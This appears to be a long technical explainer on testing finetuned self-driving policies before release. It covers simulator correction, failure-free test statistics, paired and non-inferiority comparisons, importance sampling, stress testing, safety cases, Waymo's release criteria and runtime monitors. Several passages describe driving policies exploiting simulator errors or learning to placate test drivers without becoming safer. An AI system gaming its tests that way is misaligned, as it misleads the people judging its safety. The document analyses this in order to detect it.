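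As an invented example, suppose a developer wants to know how often the car passes within a metre of someone. In 10,000 simulated drives, this happens in 3.4%. The results of 200 matched drives are:

| | Close pass on the road | No close pass on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Close pass in simulation | 5 | 1 |
| No close pass in simulation | 4 | 190 |

In the matched drives, the rate is 9 in 200 (4.5%) on the road and 6 in 200 (3.0%) in simulation. The simulated rate is therefore 1.5 points too low on average, and the corrected estimate is 3.4 + 1.5 = 4.9%. This estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 points for the 200 road drives alone. Reaching a standard error of 1.1 points without simulation would take about 340 road drives.

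If the simulator still had six close passes, but none in the scenes where they happened on the road, the averages and the corrected estimate would stay the same, but the standard error would rise to 1.9 points. The developer would then do better to ignore the simulator, even though its average would be as accurate as before.

Luo and colleagues avoid that problem in *Sim2Val* by multiplying the simulated results by a constant, which shrinks towards zero when the correlation is weak. With the best constant, the variance is

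$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right)$$

This is never larger than the variance from road drives alone.

The correction is least useful for rare crashes. If none of the 200 matched drives ends in a crash, either on the road or in simulation, the measured correction and its apparent variance are both zero. With no crashes to compare, this result doesn't prove the simulator right about them. The researchers say their method estimates averages and doesn't cover rare, severe outcomes.

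### The best published comparisons with real driving

*Sim2Val* also has the strongest results with real cars among these studies. It used NVIDIA's own reconstruction simulator and road recordings from a single driving policy.

| Scenes | Measure | Matched drives | Extra simulated drives | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | Distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
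| Intersections | Distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curves | Distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curves | Distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

The correlation between simulation and road was 0.995 for the nearest vehicle at intersections. It would take 807 drives instead of 138 to match the corrected estimate's precision with road data alone.

That correlation is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The published variance implies that the distance to the nearest vehicle had a standard deviation of about 12 metres between scenes, so much of the agreement may reflect whether other vehicles were near the car or far away. Even with a correlation of 0.995, the typical disagreement left after the best straight-line fit is 1.2 metres, by a calculation that isn't in the paper. That is harmless when the average distance is 10 metres, but it can be the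 difference between a near miss and a collision. Because one policy produced all the drives, the study also can't show whether the simulator would correctly predict how finetuning changes a policy's driving.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to robots, using a small number of paired real and simulated trials.

Several developers have tested finetuned driving policies in real vehicles. Yang and colleagues list HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2, but say that such results are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures differ. They don't give a general figure for how much of a simulated improvement carries over to the road.

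### When the training simulator is also the test

Suppose finetuning raises a policy's simulated score by $\Delta S$. Part of this is a real improvement, $\Delta R$, and the rest is a change in how much the simulator overrates the policy, $\Delta b$:

$$\Delta S = \Delta R + \Delta b$$

Training in a simulator rewards a policy equally for driving better and for exploiting the simulator's errors, and a test in the same simulator can't distinguish the two. For example, if simulated vehicles behind the policy's car never brake, the policy can reduce its collisions by learning not to drive slower than the car in the original recording. On the road, it may then fail to slow for a pedestrian.

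In *Senna-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted 1,300 high-risk recordings into reconstructed scenes. They finetuned their policy in 1,044 of them, with rule-based rewards for keeping a safe time to collision and not driving too slowly, and tested it in the other 256. They report a 30.6% reduction in at-fault collisions. Testing on held-out scenes makes it less likely that the policy improved only by memorising streets, but the same process reconstructed both the training and test scenes, so the policy may have learned to rely on errors in the reconstruction.

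The problem can arise even when a policy's training includes no simulated driving. NVIDIA's researchers turned the OmniDreams network itself into a driving policy, and it had the fewest incidents of the four policies tested in OmniDreams. OmniDreams's images may be unusually easy for this policy to interpret, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the policy also ranked first in NuRec, which renders images differently.

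Testing in a second simulator is therefore a useful check. *Lao Siji* collected simulated training drives only in AlpaSim, but also tested the policy in HUGSIM and another simulator, Odyssey. Xiong and colleagues trained their planner in a simulator without camera images, trained its vision network on images from nuPlan, and then tested the policy in HUGSIM. A second simulator can still share errors with the first. For example, AlpaSim and HUGSIM both rebuild recorded scenes and can use recorded traffic.

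As with DIAL, some of the *Lao Siji* scores are optimistic, because the team used its development scenes to select the training recipe, the settings for running the policy and the final random seed. The competition's private leaderboard is a fairer test.

Because finetuning can change the simulator's error, a correction measured on the parent policy may be wrong for the finetuned one. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reuses the older data by training a network to predict road results from simulation, earlier policy versions and other locations. The network's predictions then replace $S$ in the correction formula. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in tests on driving and robot manipulation, without matched drives. The correction term still requires road results from the policy under test, so a developer can't estimate it until the finetuned policy has driven on real roads.

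## How much testing does it take to show that a finetuned policy is safe enough?

Serious failures are rare, so a finite test can miss them even in a perfect simulator. The amount of testing needed depends on whether the developer wants to show that the policy's rate of harm is below a stated limit, or only that the policy is no worse than the one it replaces. The comparison usually takes less testing, but it doesn't establish that the old policy was safe.

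### No failures in n trials

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After such a clean result, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

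The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If the policy fails once in $n$ trials, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and two failures raise it to about $6.3/n$.

A policy is likely to pass a test of this length only if it fails much less often than the limit allows. A policy that fails exactly at the limiting rate has a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. The chance is 22% at half the limiting rate and 74% at a tenth of it.

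### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driving, using the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States as the limit.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
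| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The last column allows for failures during the test and comes from

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate per mile and $\lambda_1$ is the policy's true rate. The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

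Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because the calculation treats the rate for human drivers as known. People don't report every crash, and the rate changes over time. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Fleets have grown since then. A 2025 comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, cited by Yang and colleagues in their study of erased pedestrians, covered 56.7 million miles. That is plenty for assessing crash and injury rates, but only about a fifth of the minimum needed to assess death rates.

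Miles driven by the original policy can't automatically count toward validating the finetuned one, though. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan et al., 2021) points out that changing a vehicle's configuration may require a completely new test. Even the 1.6 million miles for crashes would take 100 cars about a month, so a developer who finetunes every few weeks would never finish testing one version before the next was ready.

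### From scenes to a rate per mile

Suppose a developer runs a policy in closed loop through 1,505 long-tail scenes, as many as there are in Waymo's test set, and it never fails. By the rule of three, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most about 0.2% of such scenes, provided the scenes tested are a random sample of the ones the car will meet. If the scenes were divided equally among eleven categories, each would have about 137, and the limit for any single category would rise to about 2.2%.

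To convert any of these limits to a rate per mile, the developer has to multiply it by how often the car meets such scenes. If about 0.03% of miles contain one, as in Waymo's logs, the car meets one every 3,100 miles, and the limit becomes 64 failures per 100 million miles. The challenge page's figure of 0.003% would lower the limit to about 6 per 100 million. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the estimate of how often the car meets such scenes.

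Exposure also determines where more testing helps. In this invented example, the policy passes 3,000 scenes of each type:

| Situation | Car meets it every | Limit per scene | Limit per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 100 miles | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Debris in the lane | 1,000 miles | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| Ambulance crosses on red | 10,000 miles | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |

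The pedestrian scenes dominate. With exposure $\lambda_k$ and failure probability $p_k$ as in the earlier formula for harm per mile, and $n_k$ clean scenes of type $k$, the chance of a clean result everywhere is about $e^{-\sum_k n_k p_k}$. That chance is at least 5% only if $\sum_k n_k p_k \le 3$, which gives

$$\sum_k \lambda_k p_k \;\le\; 3\,\max_k \frac{\lambda_k}{n_k}$$

The overall limit here is therefore 1 in 100,000 miles. Another 10,000 ambulance scenes wouldn't lower it, but ten times as many pedestrian scenes would lower it to 1 in a million miles.

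Testing is most efficient when $n_k$ is proportional to $\lambda_k$. If the scenes represent everything the car would meet in $M$ miles, the limit is $3/M$, the same as for driving those miles. Scene testing then saves only the uneventful miles between scenes. The developer can reasonably skip those miles if there is evidence that the policy almost never fails there. A policy that crashed once per million uneventful miles would crash 100 times per 100 million miles, more than the limit of 64 calculated for the rare scenes.

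### Comparing a policy with its parent on the same scenes

For the question of whether finetuning made a policy worse, a developer can run both versions through identical scenes, with the same starting positions and traffic. Suppose the parent collides in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the finetuned policy in 90:

| | Finetuned policy collides | Finetuned policy doesn't collide |
|---|---|---|
| Parent collides | 70 | 30 |
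| Parent doesn't collide | 20 | 9,880 |

Finetuning removed 30 collisions and added 20. The other 9,950 scenes had the same outcome with both policies, so they carry no information about which one is better. If finetuning made no overall difference, each of the 50 changed scenes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 is

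$$p = 2\sum_{i=30}^{50}\binom{50}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 0.20$$

A difference of this size would therefore appear about one time in five by chance. This calculation is an exact version of McNemar's test. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of test on their edited images. Showing SimLingo the pedestrian turned 21 collisions into clean passes and 30 clean passes into collisions, a difference that is also compatible with chance.

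Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. The difference of 10 collisions has a standard error of about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. If each policy had driven its own random set of 10,000 scenes, the standard error would be about $\sqrt{190} \approx 14$, and matching the paired test's precision would take almost four times as many scenes.

Even so, 10,000 scenes are too few here. If the proportions stayed the same in 20,000 scenes, the split would be 60 to 40 and $p$ would still be 0.057. For an 80% chance of getting $p$ below 0.05, the test would need about 194 changed scenes, or 39,000 scenes in all.

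### How much worse is acceptable?

A $p$ of 0.20 doesn't show that the two policies are equally safe, because a small test can give a high $p$ even if finetuning made the policy much less safe. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that any increase in failures is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand.

In the example, the collision rate changed by −10 per 10,000 scenes with a standard error of 7.1. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the change is

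$$-10 + 1.645 \times 7.1 \approx +1.6$$

The data therefore rule out an increase of more than about 1.6 collisions per 10,000 scenes. The finetuned policy would pass with a margin of 5 collisions per 10,000 scenes and fail with a margin of 1. Kalra and Paddock mention that such a test could reduce the road miles needed, if people accepted automated cars that were probably better than human drivers but might be slightly worse.

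The margin, or how much worse a new version may be and still pass, is a safety decision that can't be derived from statistics alone. The allowed losses can also add up: if each release may be up to 5% worse than the last, the policy could be 63% worse after ten releases even though each one passed. Comparing each new version with a fixed reference as well as the version before it prevents this.

### Why every new collision needs a review

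Like RFS, the test doesn't account for how severe a failure is or how often the situation behind it occurs. If the 30 collisions that finetuning removed were low-speed scrapes and the 20 it added involved pedestrians, the policy got worse.

Engineers should therefore replay each of the 20 new collisions several times, because many policies sample their plans at random and some simulators don't repeat exactly. Running the parent policy twice on the full set shows how many outcomes change without any finetuning. The engineers can then look for a common cause of the new collisions.

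Suppose eight of the new collisions involve cyclists and finetuning removed no cyclist collisions. Taken alone, a split of 8 to 0 has a $p$ of 0.008. But a cluster like this is less surprising when there are eleven categories to search, and multiplying by eleven to correct for that gives 0.09. A sensible next step is to test both policies on new cyclist scenes. If the cluster is real, the developer has found a specific fault that can't be seen in the total of 90 collisions.

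### Making rare events common

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, use the title's phrase for the difficulty that safety-critical events almost never occur among the huge number of possible traffic situations. The relative error of a failure rate estimated from $n$ random trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

which follows from the single-trial formula in *Safe Start* (2026). An error of 10% requires about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, which needs about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures. Cars fail far less often.

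Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting for it. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a traffic situation $x$ in ordinary driving and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_A(x_i)\,W(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right answer, because $q$ cancels:

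$$\sum_x q(x)\,\mathbf{1}_A(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}_A(x)$$

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out in one in every 10,000 ordinary scenes, and the policy hits 5% of these pedestrians. The true rate is then 5 collisions per million scenes. If the simulator makes a pedestrian step out in one scene out of ten, 10,000 tests produce about 50 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 0.001 because the simulator makes pedestrians step out 1,000 times as often, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 10{,}000$, again 5 per million. Random testing would need about 10 million scenes to produce 50 collisions.

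Real traffic is harder because a run contains many manoeuvres, and its weight is the product of the weights for each one. If a test alters 20 manoeuvres and each weight is either one half or two, the product can range from about a millionth to about a million. A few runs can then account for most of the estimate. Feng and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by altering the manoeuvres of only the most dangerous nearby vehicle, and only at critical moments. They changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

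In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when other vehicles should behave dangerously. They discarded the uneventful moments from its training data, which made learning possible. Each test was a 400-metre drive on a simulated highway.

| | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
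| Tests needed for an error of about 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

The trained traffic caused crashes 20,000 times as often but cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100, because the crashes had uneven weights. By a calculation that isn't in the paper, about 290 weighted crashes were as informative as 30 ordinary ones.

The researchers also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic.

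### What the speed-up depends on

The weights are correct only if the model of ordinary driving is correct. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes is a tenth of the true rate. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same average result as their simulation of ordinary traffic. The 2021 model came from data on dry highways in daylight. The 2023 study mainly varied other vehicles and road layouts, and left conditions such as weather for later work. Neither study tested an end-to-end policy finetuned on preferences.

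The test must also give a nonzero probability to every situation that could cause a crash. The 2021 study ensured this by sampling some manoeuvres from their ordinary distribution, even at critical moments. But the test can still miss a failure if the situation that causes it has a very small probability.

Trained test traffic can miss failures, particularly after finetuning, because it reflects assumptions about how the car drives. Suppose finetuning adds a failure that the trained traffic doesn't provoke and that ordinary traffic causes once per million tests, which is six times the original policy's entire crash rate. A run of 91,000 tests would miss it more than 90% of the time, and the estimated crash rate would look precise but be far too low. A developer should therefore mix in ordinary traffic and retrain the test traffic against the finetuned policy.

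Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the traffic to the vehicle under test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives confidence limits that hold for a finite number of weighted simulations, not only as that number approaches infinity.

A policy that samples its plans at random can also produce a terrible plan in an ordinary scene. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a model's own random outputs rather than to its surroundings. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling in the settings they could check best. They didn't test driving policies, but the method suits this kind of failure.

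### Searching for failures without estimating a rate

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a search in which a reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise. It looks for the sequence $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{subject to a failure by time } T$$

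where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at time $t$. A collision caused by an ordinary pedestrian and a brief sensor error therefore ranks above one that requires three drivers to swerve at once. The search doesn't need access to the policy's internal workings.

The search returns an example of a failure, and the probability of that example isn't the policy's failure rate. Thousands of less likely sequences may together cause more crashes than the most likely one. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the policy is safe either. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, also found that the method tends to return unavoidable collisions and repeat the same type of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the search's reward, it found a more varied set of failures.

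A variant that Lee tested on aircraft collision avoidance is especially suitable after finetuning. It runs two systems side by side and looks for situations where one fails and the other doesn't. Running the finetuned policy alongside its parent would search directly for new failures, and the parent's success in the same situations would show that those failures were avoidable.

Early demonstrations on cars used fairly simple planners, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a related method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found failures where random testing found none.

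Every simulation method tests a finite number of conditions, so a policy might pass in clear air and in thick fog but fail in light fog. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) blended clear and degraded camera images and calculated how far a network's steering could change at any level of degradation in between. The resulting guarantee covers only these blended images, and their networks had about 100,000 neurons or fewer and controlled only the steering. Policies with billions of parameters are still far beyond that scale.

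### Why a test set wears out

All the calculations so far assume that the test scenes had no influence on the policy. Repeated finetuning breaks this assumption even if the scenes never enter the training data, because developers keep the versions that score well on them.

Suppose a developer makes 20 finetuned versions, all exactly as safe as the parent, and compares each with the parent on the same 10,000 scenes. With a standard error of 7 collisions and independent errors, the best of the 20 will appear to remove about 13 collisions. That is more than the 10 in the earlier example, even though no version is safer than the parent. If each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. This chance is lower if the versions resemble one another, but the problem remains.

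Looking at individual failures makes a test even weaker evidence of safety. If engineers study 20 collisions and finetune until they disappear, a clean result on those scenes shows only that the repair worked on them. The rule of three then doesn't apply, because the scenes are no longer a random sample of what the policy will encounter.

A test set can be reused for more versions if developers get less feedback from it. Suppose a separate team tells the developers only whether a version passed, and testing stops at the first pass. To keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5% over 20 versions, the chance for each version must be limited to 0.25%. Since $\ln 0.0025$ is about −6, a clean run must contain $6/p$ scenes instead of $3/p$. Twenty attempts then need twice as many scenes as one, whereas using a fresh set for every attempt would need 20 times as many. But the developers don't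 learn why a version failed, so they need other scenes for finding faults.

Reserving scenes for testing removes from training the rare scenes that would be most useful there. Waymo reserved 1,505 of its 4,021 segments, or 37%. If such a situation occurs once every 3,100 miles, replacing the reserved segments would require about 4.7 million miles of logs, or fewer if one rare mile yields several scenes. Showing that a policy fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenes would take 30,000 reserved scenes, and the policy would have to pass all of them.

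Reserved scenes from a different place can also reveal conclusions that hold only locally. Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on 88 images of Boston before analysing 148 from Singapore, and four held. The policies ranked similarly by planned distance in both cities, but only 60% of the values measured in Singapore fell within the confidence intervals from Boston. A developer expanding to a new city would need to reserve scenes there too.

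## What does a release decision rest on besides test scores?

Even a precise test result applies only to one version of a policy under the conditions of the test. Before that version is released, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular set of roads, weather conditions and number of miles. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision.

### What a safety case contains

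UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument has a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case but does not include the case itself.

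Waymo's main claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in a given context. An acceptance criterion is a condition that must be met for the risk to be acceptable, such as that the car hits pedestrians no more often than human drivers do on the same roads. A validation target is the value that would show the criterion is met, such as a 95% upper limit on the car's rate that is below the human rate. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures.

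The company sorts hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle, its sensors and its computers. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives. Operational hazards come from running the service, including remote assistance and maintenance. Preference finetuning mainly affects behavioural hazards, but it can also affect the other two classes. For example, a policy that becomes more hesitant may need remote assistance more often.

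People who want to release a system tend to collect evidence in its favour, which Favarò and colleagues acknowledge is a known weakness of safety cases. Waymo therefore has safety specialists write the case separately from the staff who run the tests, and a separate internal reviewer checks it for bias. Part of their job is to find "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. All of these people work for Waymo, so outsiders can't tell how often a defeater has stopped a release.

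### A short case for a finetuned policy

Suppose a robotaxi company has finetuned its policy on human ratings. The main claim of its safety case might be:

*Version 12 can carry passengers without a driver on the surface streets of one city, at up to 45 mph, by day and night, except in snow or dense fog, for up to 500,000 miles, without unreasonable risk.*

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
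|---|---|---|
| 1. Finetuning improved the driving it was meant to improve | Preference scores by category; new raters' grades for the policy's own plans | One category got worse, or the new raters disagree with the score |
| 2. The car causes no more harm per mile than the human benchmark | Closed-loop simulation weighted by exposure and corrected with matched road drives | Engineers measured the simulator's error only on the parent policy |
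| 3. Finetuning added no serious new type of failure | Paired runs of parent and successor; a review of every new collision | New collisions cluster around cyclists |
| 4. The car obeys traffic law and doesn't obstruct traffic | Rule checks in simulation; records of improper stops on the road | The training reward favoured progress over yielding |
| 5. The car stays safe when a part fails | Tests with a lost camera, weak brakes and a slow computer | The tests used the parent policy |
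| 6. The company would notice an unexpected fault and limit the damage | Live monitoring, a mileage cap and a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing the version | Nobody on the night shift can stop the fleet |

The company uses the preference score in claim 1, but the other five claims would support the release almost as well without that one. No preference score could replace claim 2, because preference scores don't measure harm per mile.

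A low score is more useful here than a high one. Engineers can replay the scenes where the finetuned policy scored badly and add any dangerous ones to the review under claim 3. A high score doesn't justify skipping a scene, because it could come from the loopholes described earlier.

The operating conditions also limit which evidence counts. If raters graded only daytime scenes, their grades don't support claim 1 for night driving. The mileage cap limits the expected harm. If the evidence rules out more than two injuries per million miles, a cap of 500,000 miles means the company is accepting at most one expected injury. The company has to decide whether that is acceptable and defend its decision.

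### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate for release.

| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, inadequate functions and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what consequences |
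| Verification and validation | Tests for every requirement, and the risk from any requirement without a pass |
| Collision avoidance | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
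| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and violations per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | All notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind still turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
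| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending the service |

The reference driver for collision avoidance models an unimpaired person who is always watching the conflict. Each scenario counts for or against the policy depending on whether the policy collides and how badly someone would be hurt. More severe crashes therefore count for more, unlike in RFS.

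When reviewers assess predicted collision risk, they also check whether the candidate is worse than earlier releases and how it behaves in particular kinds of interaction. Both checks suit a finetuned policy because gains in one kind of scene can hide losses in another.

Waymo publishes the criteria without numerical targets, so readers can't tell how good a result has to be. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators must first agree on the measures, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that companies have no consensus on how to show readiness. According to the guidelines, meeting the twelve criteria isn't enough by itself, since each depends on tools and processes that the paper doesn't cover.

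No criterion automatically outranks the others, and reviewers use judgement to combine the results. They can therefore consider evidence that no formula could combine, such as a cybersecurity finding and a collision rate. However, a good overall collision rate could also outweigh a worrying result for cyclists. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a release in the past, so the process has some protection against this.

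None of the twelve criteria is a preference score. Such a score would fit best in Waymo's "hillclimbing report", a supplementary set of frequently measured indicators used to compare each version with the last and confirm that a change had the intended effect. Favarò and colleagues say the name doesn't mean that anyone formally optimises these indicators. Finetuning on a preference score does formally optimise it, so the report would need grades from new raters or a score not used in training.

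### Who approves a release

Waymo assigns each method an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision. It also approves the targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

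Besides approving or rejecting a release, the Board can exclude conditions such as denser fog, spread the release over several stages, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A finetuned policy with little testing in heavy rain could drive more of its early miles in a dry city.

### What other companies have published

NVIDIA has published a good deal about how it tests driving policies, including simulators and the matched comparisons in *Sim2Val*. Yang and colleagues also cite a reported delay of 99 milliseconds from input to plan for its Alpamayo-R1 policy, while many papers give no such figure for theirs. This research doesn't show which results would stop a release. The carmakers NVIDIA supplies also have to make their own decisions about the finished car.

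Li Auto's paper on TrajHF does not report a collision rate for its finetuned versions, but it is a research paper and can't show how the company tests the software it sells.

Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software, alongside a US average. In nearly all of these cars a human driver was supervising and could intervene, so the figures describe the driver and the software together. The mix of roads and vehicles also differs from the national one. The figures don't compare each software version with the previous one, which is the comparison that matters after finetuning.

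Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, has published papers on its GAIA world models, which generate driving video and can create rare situations for testing. Like NVIDIA's research, the papers describe a tool but don't give the score a driving policy must reach before release.

All four companies may test far more thoroughly than they disclose. Outsiders can check a published method and sometimes rerun the code, but only an auditor or regulator with access to internal records can check whether a company followed its release procedure.

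### Road stages before full release

Developers can first run the new policy silently, so that it plans continuously from live camera images while a person or the current policy drives. This exposes it to a huge amount of ordinary traffic without risk. But because the new policy never moves the car, silent running is an open-loop test with all the limits described earlier.

Silent running also produces more disagreements than people can review. If the two policies differ materially once every 100 miles, a million miles gives 10,000 cases. Engineers need a rule for choosing which ones to review, and they can miss dangerous plans that the rule ranks low.

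In the next stage, the new policy drives with a trained driver behind the wheel. This is a true closed-loop test with real road users, but the driver takes over at the most informative moments, so nobody knows whether the car would have crashed. Developers simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo includes such simulated outcomes in its predicted collision rate, so the simulator's errors also affect road results.

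A test driver can't catch every mistake in time, because at 50 km/h a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before doing anything. If the developer finetuned the policy on takeovers, a drop in takeovers is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the policy may have learned to avoid whatever makes drivers nervous without becoming safer.

In a limited release, a small part of the fleet uses the new policy in normal service. A fault that causes an incident once every 200,000 miles has a 22% chance of appearing in the first 50,000 miles and a 92% chance of appearing within 500,000. A short first stage can therefore catch common faults but will often miss a rare, serious one. Capping the first stage at 50,000 miles still helps, because it limits the expected number of incidents from this fault to 0.25.

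Assigning the old and new versions at random to cars in the same city makes the comparison fairer, because both face the same weather and roadworks. The results may still not apply elsewhere, particularly if the company started with its easiest streets. Waymo's staff then compare how the cars drive on the road with the predictions used to approve the release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this practice.

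### Checks that can override the plan

A car doesn't have to carry out every plan its network produces. Yang and colleagues describe methods that sample several candidate plans and let a separate scorer choose:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(o)} v(o, y)$$

Here $o$ is what the car observes, $\mathcal{Y}(o)$ is the set of candidates and $v$ is the scorer. This works only if at least one candidate is good. A stricter design adds a monitor that can reject every candidate and apply the brakes. Guan and colleagues note that many modern end-to-end systems retain safety filters, but also list runtime safety assurance as an unsolved problem.

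A simple monitor could calculate whether the car can still stop before an obstacle:

$$v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m \le g$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t_d$ the delay before the brakes act, $a$ the available deceleration, $m$ a safety margin and $g$ the gap to the obstacle. Take the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 19.5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a margin of 1 metre, the car needs 14.4 metres. The monitor would therefore brake after about 0.46 seconds, before the policy's late braking began at 0.7 seconds, and the car would stop a metre short. It would prevent a collision in a plan that RFS scored 10.

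The monitor has to detect the pedestrian, though, and if it relies on the same camera network as the policy, both may miss her. A separate detector, perhaps using radar or lidar, makes a shared failure less likely. A very cautious monitor creates another risk by braking for harmless objects when other vehicles are following.

Finetuning can weaken this protection even if nobody changes the monitor. Let $r_k$ be the rate of dangerous plans of type $k$ and $d_k$ the share that the monitor catches. The rate that gets through is

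$$\sum_k r_k\,(1-d_k)$$

Suppose the monitor catches 99% of late-braking plans but none that cut across the oncoming lane on a bend. The following rates are invented, per million miles:

| | Parent | Finetuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Late-braking plans | 100 | 40 |
| Corner-cutting plans | 1 | 5 |
| All dangerous plans | 101 | 45 |
| Monitor interventions | 99 | 39.6 |
| Dangerous plans that get through | 2 | 5.4 |

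After finetuning, the policy produces fewer than half as many dangerous plans and triggers the monitor less often, but more than twice as many dangerous plans reach the road. Testing the policy and the monitor separately would miss this increase if the monitor's results came from before finetuning.

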